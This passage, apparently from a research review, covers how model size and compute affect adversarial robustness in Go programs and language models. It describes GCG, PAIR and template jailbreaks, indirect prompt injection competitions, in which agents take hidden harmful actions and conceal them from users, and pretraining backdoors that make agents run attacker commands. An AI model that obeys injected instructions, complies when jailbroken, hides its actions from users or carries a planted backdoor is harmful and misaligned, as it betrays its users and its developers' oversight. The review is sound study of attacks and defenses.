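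Wu gives a similar explanation in the Go Magic interview. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is false and won't keep the group alive. The rule fails when a group loops back on itself, because two eyes that look false can then be real. People find this confusing at first but usually understand it after a few examples, while a network keeps applying the pattern that works for ordinary groups. As with counting liberties, self-play produces too few looped groups to correct the error.

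Tseng and colleagues propose finding attacks more efficiently, which would let a defender train against many more of them, since the search for attacks was the bottleneck in the nine-round experiment. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents. They cite PSRO, which keeps a collection of strategies, and DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by approximating a strategy that no opponent can exploit. These methods might automatically discover and remove weaknesses like the cyclic one.

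A program could also keep learning while attackers probe it. This would change the threat model, because all the attacks so far relied on a victim that does not learn from its losses.

### KataGo's transformers in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. In May 2024 its developers began releasing a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because doing so would have required extra engineering. In July 2026 the developers added support for transformers, which they described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks, and in late August they began switching the main training run to them.

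The project's announcements include no robustness tests of these networks, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a new adversary against KataGo. The new transformers were trained far more than the one that Tseng and colleagues beat, so they would be a much better test of whether a strong transformer can learn to judge rings.

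## Language models in controlled experiments: size, attack compute and adversarial training

Developers release families of language models that share a design but differ greatly in size, so the effect of size is easier to isolate than in image classifiers or Go programs, which usually differ in several ways at once. Howe and colleagues used two of these families to vary model size, attack compute and defense compute separately.

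### Models and tasks

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of open research models whose developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens. The other family, Qwen2.5, performs much better and is closer to commercial systems, but it is less uniform. Its developers trained the models in several further stages and have not released the data. Howe's team used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

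They turned most of these models into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of its task. The comparison can cover three orders of magnitude in size because even tiny models can do most of these tasks and the answers are clearly right or wrong.

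The table gives the lowest accuracy that the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers reached without an attack.

| Task | Question | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
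| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. It uses the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training. An attack succeeds if GPT-4o judges that the chatbot refused the original request but answered the attacked version.

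### How the attacks search

All three attacks in the study add a short string of tokens to the prompt, normally at the end, and leave the rest unchanged. The simplest attack tries random tokens.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches much more efficiently. For a prompt *x*, it looks for the string *s* that makes the model *f* most likely to give a chosen wrong answer *t*:

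$$\min_{s\in V^{10}} L\big(f(x,s),\,t\big)$$

*V* is the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, so the attack improves one string step by step. A single gradient calculation estimates how each of the 500,000 possible one-token swaps would change the loss. These estimates are rough because gradients are accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore shortlists the 256 most promising replacements for each position, runs the model on 128 of these swaps and keeps the best.

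GCG attacks a chatbot by raising the probability that its answer will begin by agreeing to the request, since a model that has started to comply often continues. The attack uses this target because a chatbot, unlike a classifier, has no wrong label to aim for.

BEAST, the third attack, needs no gradients. It builds a 25-token string one token at a time. At each step it extends each of seven partial strings in seven ways, using tokens from a small language model, and keeps the seven results with the lowest loss. It is weaker than GCG in these experiments.

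### What size does without safety training

Larger Pythia classifiers often resist GCG better, but not on every task. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack success rate was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length task.

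Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. Larger models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not clearly better on helpfulness and no better on spam. The differences between sizes were generally smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributes.

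The film-review result may overstate the benefit of size. The smallest Pythia model mislabels about 14% of reviews without any attack, so many of its correct answers were probably marginal and easy for an attack to reverse. Counting only inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack does not remove this effect. On spam, where every size is at least 98% accurate, larger models start with a much smaller advantage in accuracy, and the trend is less favorable to them.

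On StrongREJECT, by contrast, each Qwen2.5 model resisted GCG better than the next smaller one. Howe's team think this is because these models had been trained to refuse, and larger models learn more from each safety example. The results of their own adversarial training, described below, support this explanation. But Qwen's developers have not published enough about their safety training to rule out differences between sizes. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 56% of the requests, compared with 98% for the largest, so it had clearly learned less from whatever training it received.

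*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger safety-trained models resist GCG better. Its less reassuring explanation is that larger models may give the attack a more complicated loss to minimize, making effective strings harder to find. If so, the inputs that break a large model still exist, and a different search might find them. The study also found that a common way of scoring attacks, which only checks how the answer begins, greatly overstates their success.

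Other kinds of language model show equally uneven trends. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on three reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The reward models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and, as far as the researchers know, no adversarial training. Attacks that inserted sentences into the text succeeded more often as model size increased, but across all attacks the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

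*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied models that search for relevant documents. A scaling law fitted the robustness of ordinary models poorly, but the same kind of law fitted well after adversarial training. The weak form of the scaling hypothesis predicts this pattern.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more favorable result from 21 language models. Each model received a few labeled examples in its prompt, some with flipped labels. Models with greater capacity generally tolerated more flipped labels, although one with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion. Models that couldn't do the task well from correct examples had almost no tolerance. Learning from examples despite a few errors is a useful ability, so its growth with general competence is unsurprising. Flipping labels also gives an attacker far less freedom than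 choosing any string of tokens, so this result doesn't conflict with the failures under GCG.

### How attack success grows with compute

The effect of attack compute is much more regular. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute that an attacker uses on each input, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

The left side is the odds that the attack succeeds. The constant *b* reflects how vulnerable the model is to begin with, and *a* sets how quickly the odds rise with compute. Suppose an attack has a 1% success rate. If *a* is 1, ten times the compute raises the rate to about 9%, and a hundred times raises it to about 50%. If *a* is 0.5, a hundred times the compute raises it only to about 9%.

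A model can therefore look safe in a test that stops early, even though the same attack would usually succeed with a larger budget. Developers can also use the curve to estimate the success rate at budgets somewhat larger than those they have tested, provided the attacker uses the same method.

Howe and colleagues compare model sizes by measuring attack compute as a share of pretraining compute. For Pythia, this amounts to counting attack steps. Each step runs the model a fixed number of times, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Pretraining compute grows in the same proportion, because every Pythia model is trained on 300 billion tokens. A larger Pythia model that does better on this measure has therefore withstood more steps, and doesn't just take more compute to run.

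By this measure, larger models usually start with a lower attack success rate and often have a smaller *a*. However, size hardly affected *a* when GCG attacked the password and word-length classifiers, and on spam, BEAST gained more from extra compute against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones.

### The adversarial training loop

Howe and colleagues started adversarial training from the finished classifiers and an empty pool of attacked examples. Each round of training had four steps:

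1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current version of the model.
2. Add the attacked examples to the pool.
3. Train on 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are clean.
4. Save a copy of the model for testing.

The sampling favors recent attacks and those that cause the highest loss. The attack also gets stronger over time, from 8 steps of GCG per example to 64, because after several rounds the model resists weak attacks too well for them to produce useful training examples. The final tests use 128 steps.

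On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same or improved, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it in image classifiers. A string of odd tokens at the end of an email has little to do with whether the email is spam, so a classifier can probably learn to ignore it without losing useful information.

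Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller models. But each round took more compute, and so did the training as a whole. Larger models kept any initial advantage in robustness, but adversarial training did not increase it.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated these trends from the data that Howe's team released, using a method registered before looking at the results. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and measures the compute needed to bring GCG's success rate on spam down to 10%. For a model with *N* parameters, this defense compute grows roughly as

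$$C_{\text{defense}}\propto N^{0.60}$$

A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defense compute, although it needs only about 38% as many training examples. Pretraining compute for Pythia grows faster, in proportion to *N*, so defense compute falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, and the training procedure makes it harder to interpret. To use similar amounts of compute at each size, Howe's team gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest 5. The attack therefore strengthened more slowly for small models, which may have wasted some of their training and made them appear to need more compute to defend than they do. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but they give an exponent anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87, a range too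 wide to show whether the differing rounds affected the estimate.

### Attacks that the model did not train on

A defender rarely knows exactly which attack to expect. Models of all sizes trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, the weaker attack, roughly in proportion to their robustness against GCG. Training against random tokens gave much less protection. It lowered GCG's success rate against the smallest models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited even less. In Canale's analysis, no model trained only on random tokens reached the 10% target, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

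Howe and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training against GCG strings at the end of a prompt protects models when the string is placed elsewhere. When they inserted it 90% of the way through the prompt, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection on spam, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size, though they ran this test only once per model because it takes much more compute.

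The models had evidently learned something narrower than "ignore irrelevant text". A person who had learned to ignore nonsense at the end of an email would also ignore it at the start. KataGo's defenses were similarly limited, stopping the rings used in training but not new variants.

Larger models generalized better to the small change in position. Even larger models might cope with bigger changes, or the developer could train on strings in every position. The second option would probably take much less compute, but it works only for changes that the developer thinks of.

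### The offense-defense slope

Since both attackers and defenders benefit from more compute, Howe and colleagues plotted one against the other. The horizontal axis shows the compute used for adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows the compute needed per input to reach a 2% attack success rate. Both are shares of pretraining compute on logarithmic scales. For each model size, the points lie roughly along a line with slope *s*, which means that

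$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defense}}^{\,s}$$

If the defender doubles their compute, the attacker must multiply theirs by 2^*s* to keep the same success rate. When *s* is 0.5, that is only 1.41 times as much, so an attacker who also doubles their compute raises the success rate above 2%. The defender has to use four times as much compute to make the attacker use twice as much, and a hundred times as much to make the attacker use ten times as much.

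If the slope were 1, neither side would gain when both increased their compute by the same factor. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers gained. It was lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training.

But with the same share of pretraining compute spent on defense, attacking a larger model took a larger share of its pretraining compute. If this trend continued, a single successful attack would eventually take more compute than the whole defense. Howe's team conclude that attackers have the advantage at any given model size, but defenders could gain it in the long run if models keep growing.

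These findings are compatible because one compares different amounts of training for the same model and the other compares different models. However, a developer who stopped increasing model size would see only the unfavorable slope from further training.

The slope measures how the compute needed for attack and defense grows, not how much either side needs. A developer runs adversarial training once to protect every copy of the model, while an attacker has to spend compute on each input. Even with a slope below 1, a defense may therefore make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. But a 2% success rate is enough for a spammer who can send many messages.

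### How far the trend toward defenders can be extended

Canale's estimate gives a rough idea of how quickly attack compute might outgrow defense compute as models get larger. For a fixed number of attack steps, the compute to attack one input grows in proportion to model size *N*, while the compute to defend the model grows as *N*^0.60. The ratio of attack compute to defense compute therefore grows as *N*^0.40, or about 2.5 times for each tenfold increase in size.

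The attacks on the chart by Howe and colleagues use up to roughly a millionth of pretraining compute per input, while Canale's largest model needed about 0.03% for its defense, or 300 times as much. If that gap shrank by a factor of 2.5 with each tenfold increase in model size, closing it would take about six such increases, resulting in a model with thousands of trillions of parameters. Using the ends of the 95% interval for the exponent, the number of increases would range from about four to eleven.

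This calculation combines different target success rates, so its compute estimate is accurate only to within about an order of magnitude. Results also differ somewhat between tasks. On film reviews, for example, the exponent was 0.35, which would close the gap sooner. Even so, the calculation suggests that defenders would reach this advantage, if at all, only with models far larger than those tested.

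There is some evidence that the trend is stable. When Canale fitted all but the largest model, the fit predicted the largest model's defense compute within the margin of error. However, this tests extrapolation by a factor of about two, not a million. Defense compute also appeared to rise faster at larger model sizes, though the effect was not statistically significant. Canale proves that when total compute is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the compute needed for large ones, because the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. This may apply to robustness if a few kinds of attack become harder to stop as models grow.

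Some details of the experiment add to the uncertainty. The chart covers nine Pythia sizes, up to 6.7 billion parameters. Each test used 500 examples, so a 2% success rate means only about ten successful attacks. The shift between sizes was also less clear in Qwen2.5, the better guide to modern models, than in Pythia.

The biggest assumption in using the chart as a forecast is that attackers and defenders keep using the same methods. A more efficient attack would lower every line on the chart, and a more efficient defense would raise them. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is a slow way to generate training examples. They say that searching over a model's internal activations instead of its input tokens might improve the slope for defenders. The chart is most useful for comparing methods, because who will win depends too heavily on which methods people invent.

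### Compute needed for an even chance of success

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute attackers use against chatbots. Its main metric is the average compute per request, in teraFLOP (trillions of operations), that an attacker uses to reach a 50% success rate. This resembles the "work factor" in cryptography, the effort needed to break a code.

The experiments tested Qwen2.5 Instruct models on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request. Besides GCG, they included two attacks that produce readable prompts. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made wrappers, such as a role-play scenario, and tries another if the first fails.

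| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from 0.5 to 7 billion | Success within ten steps, 0.5 and 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% and 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% and 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% and 94% |

The middle columns give the compute needed for 50% success. The increases were almost the same on a second set of 100 requests, which partly overlapped the first, at 19.8 times for GCG and 2.7 times for templates.

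Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against GCG but barely against attacks that need little compute. The increases in compute exaggerate this contrast, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each run of it takes about 15 times as much compute. If all of GCG's compute grew at that rate, attacking the larger model would take 15 times as much compute even if it were no harder to break, and only the remaining factor of 1.3 would come from extra steps.

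The attacker's compute also includes that of a judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks every answer. The judge uses the same compute whichever model is under attack. This reduces the effect of model size on the total, so the number of GCG steps must have risen by more than a factor of 1.3.

The judge accounts for an even larger share of the compute in the template attack. At the reported answer lengths, the smallest model uses only about 0.2 to 0.3 teraFLOP per answer, so most of the 8.2 teraFLOP must come from the judge. An attacker who read the answers personally would not need the judge's compute. The compute for the template attack would then also rise by roughly 15 times or more between the two models, assuming answers of similar length and at least as many attempts.

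Success within a fixed number of steps is a fairer test of whether size makes a model harder to break, because it ignores how much compute each step takes. By that measure, the larger model resisted GCG on 27% of requests, compared with 1% for the smaller model. It resisted templates on 6%, compared with 1%, and PAIR on 3%. Size still helps more against GCG, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 20 times and 2.8 times. The ten-step limit is also low for GCG, given that Howe's team used up to 128 steps.

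The judge's verdicts are another weak point. In the researchers' own example of a successful PAIR attack, the rewriting model eventually turns a request about pirated files into a question about how to share open-source software. The judge then counts the chatbot's harmless answer as unsafe. Errors like this inflate PAIR's success rate, though it is unclear by how much.

Training affected vulnerability at least as much as size did. Ehghaghi's team compared four stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GCG succeeded within ten steps on every request to the original model, but on only 31% after the developers fine-tuned it on example conversations. Over two further stages of training, aimed largely at better answers, GCG's success rate rose to 54% and the template attack's rose from 50% to 90%. Training that makes a model more useful can therefore reduce its robustness without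 changing its size.

Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to a different kind of attack. Against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, PAIR's success rate was 75%, down from 98% against the ordinary version, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers suggest this happened because the extra training used attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

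An attacker can also save compute by searching for attack strings on a smaller model and then using them on a larger one. Ehghaghi's team optimized GCG strings on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which is about 16 times larger. The strings worked on 15% of requests in the first set and 6% in the second. The success rate soon leveled off, so more searching on the small model would probably not have helped much. But an attacker who accepts those success rates could do nearly all the computation on the small model.

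## Capability and robustness across released language models

Howe and colleagues could change a model's size while keeping most other things the same. Released models are harder to compare because the companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most safety work. But released models have the advantage that many people have attacked them, using any method they could think of.

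### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents, which use tools such as databases and payment systems on someone's behalf. In one of the 44 simulated settings, they tried to get another patient's records from an agent working as a medical clerk. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts without knowing which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

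Attackers could message the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%.

The organizers then replayed 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models and compared the results with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but the pattern was inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but was not proportionally more robust. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar capabilities but very different robustness. The second comparison is less reliable because o4-mini was not in the competition and faced only attacks designed for other models, which may make it look more robust than it is.

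*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect injection attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. For example, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark one about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, so they had more information than most real attackers would.

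Attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the differences. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successful attacks on each model continued at a roughly steady rate.

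Across 13 models, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but the correlation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true correlation could be fairly strong and negative, absent, or weakly positive.

A summary published with *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AI Security Institute researcher (Davies, 2025), gives an *R*² of 0.097 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Capability would then account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. But this may be the same result that Dziemian's team reported, because Davies's data also come from a competition with Gray Swan and the square of the team's correlation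 of −0.31 is 0.096.

A weak trend also appears in newer models. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compared ten models' scores with and without controlled disturbances to their work. More capable models tended to lose less, but the losses of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are almost equally capable, differed more than tenfold on one benchmark. The models' ranking on that benchmark was also only weakly related to their ranking on the other. The study did not search for attacks against each model, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness.

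### Separating capability from safety work

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. In the second competition, robustness increased with capability across the three Claude models. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5%, Sonnet 4.5 had 1.0% and Haiku 4.5, the smallest, had 1.3%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier.

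Howe's team suggested that larger models learn more from each safety example, which would produce this ordering. Anthropic may also have given its larger models more safety training. The test conditions also differed slightly, since Haiku reasoned before it answered and the other two models did not.

Differences between developers were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more for robustness than its capability.

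Davies recalls that some people expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to refuse harmful requests, but sees no evidence yet that this is the main reason for recent gains in robustness. In one comparison from the talk, the institute's experts took about five hours to jailbreak a model for help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both cases, but its developer had concentrated its safety work on biology. That work can include separate filters as well as training, so the comparison shows the effect of the developer's effort but not how robust the model itself has become.

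Attacks replayed from one model on another also suggest that models share weaknesses and differ mainly in how many of them training has removed. When Dziemian's team tried 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the other models, they worked 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One attack template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

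These 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Three Claude models in order of release

If robustness came with general progress, each new model from a developer should be harder to break than the last. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, starting with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together and adding the newer Fable 5.1 some months later.

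All three models faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacking language model writes several versions of a request, keeps those that come closest to working and rewrites them, for up to three rounds. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using a tactic such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as a jailbreak if at least four judges rated the answer harmful.

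| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only responses | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only responses | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

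Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then fell below Opus 4.8's level. But much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from returning no response to 44% of attempts. Among attempts that got a response, tree search broke the two models at nearly the same rate. Returning no response does protect against misuse, but it makes a model less useful if it also happens on harmless requests. The study did not measure whether it does.

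The difference in persuasion remains after this adjustment and is the best evidence that Fable 5.1 became easier to break. But the attacking model also changed between the two rounds of testing. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped about equally with both attacks, whereas the gap was far larger for persuasion. That argument is not very strong, because an attacker with only one chance may depend more on how well it writes. Rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

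Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models, however many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. Opus 4.8 was the least robust when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 was the least robust when at least three were required. The changes also varied by subject. Under tree search, the attack success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 was less robust overall.

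### Simple attacks that recent models resist

Franco's study also contains some of the best evidence of progress. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each received nearly 47,000 attempts that used fixed disguises, such as encoding a request, splitting it into pieces or placing it in a standard role-play. The attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Such tricks once worked well on chatbots, but someone who only copies them from the internet would now rarely succeed against these two models.

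Greater capability probably helps models resist disguised requests, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful, and stronger models are better at reading unusual encodings. The same skill would let a model without safety training comply, so safety training has to teach the model how to respond once it has decoded the request. These disguises are also widely known, so developers can train against them. Attacks that adapt or persuade succeed much more often, which suggests that models have learned to resist familiar tricks better than new ways of framing a request.

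### Small comparisons of open models by size

Two studies from November 2026 compared open models of different sizes and found no reliable benefit. Neither can rule one out.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave 250 harmful prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be harder to break, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. Because this correlation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), the researchers conclude that size does not predict robustness. But with seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.8 in magnitude to pass the usual threshold, so even a fairly strong relationship would often miss it.

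The scores are also doubtful because the judge was Phi-4, the largest of the seven models tested, and nobody had properly checked its ratings against human ones. It rated 29.1% of answers as at least partly harmful but only 2.6% as clearly harmful. Mistral-7B was by far the most vulnerable, at 62%, while two Llama models of almost the same size scored below 19%. The difference between developers is again larger than size can explain.

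In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked several sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma. They adjusted the numerical representation of a prompt to make a harmful answer more likely, then converted the result back into text. Attack success did not consistently rise or fall with size in any family. It peaked at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma.

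The Qwen2.5 result appears to conflict with the experiments by Howe's team, in which each model up to 14 billion parameters resisted greedy coordinate gradient better than the next smaller one. The difference in attacks may be enough to explain this. The prompts in the Qwen2.5 test may also have suited the 14-billion-parameter model unusually well, because a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 of that size wrote them. Each family has only a few sizes, so one irregular model can change the apparent trend.

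### How much a successful attack yields

Attack success rates don't measure how useful the answers are. A weak model may agree to a harmful request and then get the details wrong, while a more capable one could give an attacker something that works.

Greater capability can also create new ways to attack a model. For example, long prompts filled with examples of bad behavior often work better on larger models. These attacks appeared in 2024, once models could accept prompts of that length, and they exploit the same ability to learn from examples that makes larger models useful for new tasks.

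Complicated jailbreaks tend to make models perform worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured this tax by comparing models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, with and without each of 28 jailbreaks. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used a cipher, so the model had to decode the question before answering. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

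On average, jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) and Opus 4.6's by 7.7% (7.1 points) when Opus reasoned at maximum length. These losses correspond to drops from roughly 62% to 41% for Haiku and from roughly 92% to 85% for Opus. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference came from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in the transcripts the team examined, models that decoded a question were much more likely to answer it correctly. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance very little for every model except Haiku. The jailbreak tax was also higher for questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all models on GPQA and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mainly on recall.

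This experiment measured only how well a model performs under a jailbreak, so it does not show that Opus is easier to jailbreak. It used ordinary benchmark questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and part of the advantage came from letting Opus 4.6 reason at length. Real misuse may involve longer tasks than multiple-choice questions, and in a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance. Still, Zhu and colleagues make a good case that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a strong model's answers useless. Even if a larger model is jailbroken less often than a smaller one, it could still give attackers more help.

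### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before a model exists, by planting documents where a developer will collect training data. This is called data poisoning. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

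Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing normal writing followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

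With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models see more clean text between poisoned documents, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

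The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to do this.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant the same few documents. Their experiments directly support the weaker claim that it does not get harder. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the behavior they taught, producing gibberish, is unusually simple. They did not test whether the backdoor from pretraining would survive the training developers do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened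 a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior, in which a backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

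| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the user's request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string planted in other material | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The percentages are how often the attack worked at least once in 32 tries at the same task. All three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so this comparison isolates the effect of model size better than one in which the data also grow. Larger models were consistently more vulnerable, and the poison did not noticeably reduce their ordinary abilities.

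The study does not confirm that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. At their lowest poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 short documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 longer ones. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 1.4% of tasks with the rare trigger, in a single training run. A similar volume of poisoned text had reliably made Souly's models produce gibberish. The experiments differ in several ways, but a harmful action that must survive later training probably requires much more poisoned text.

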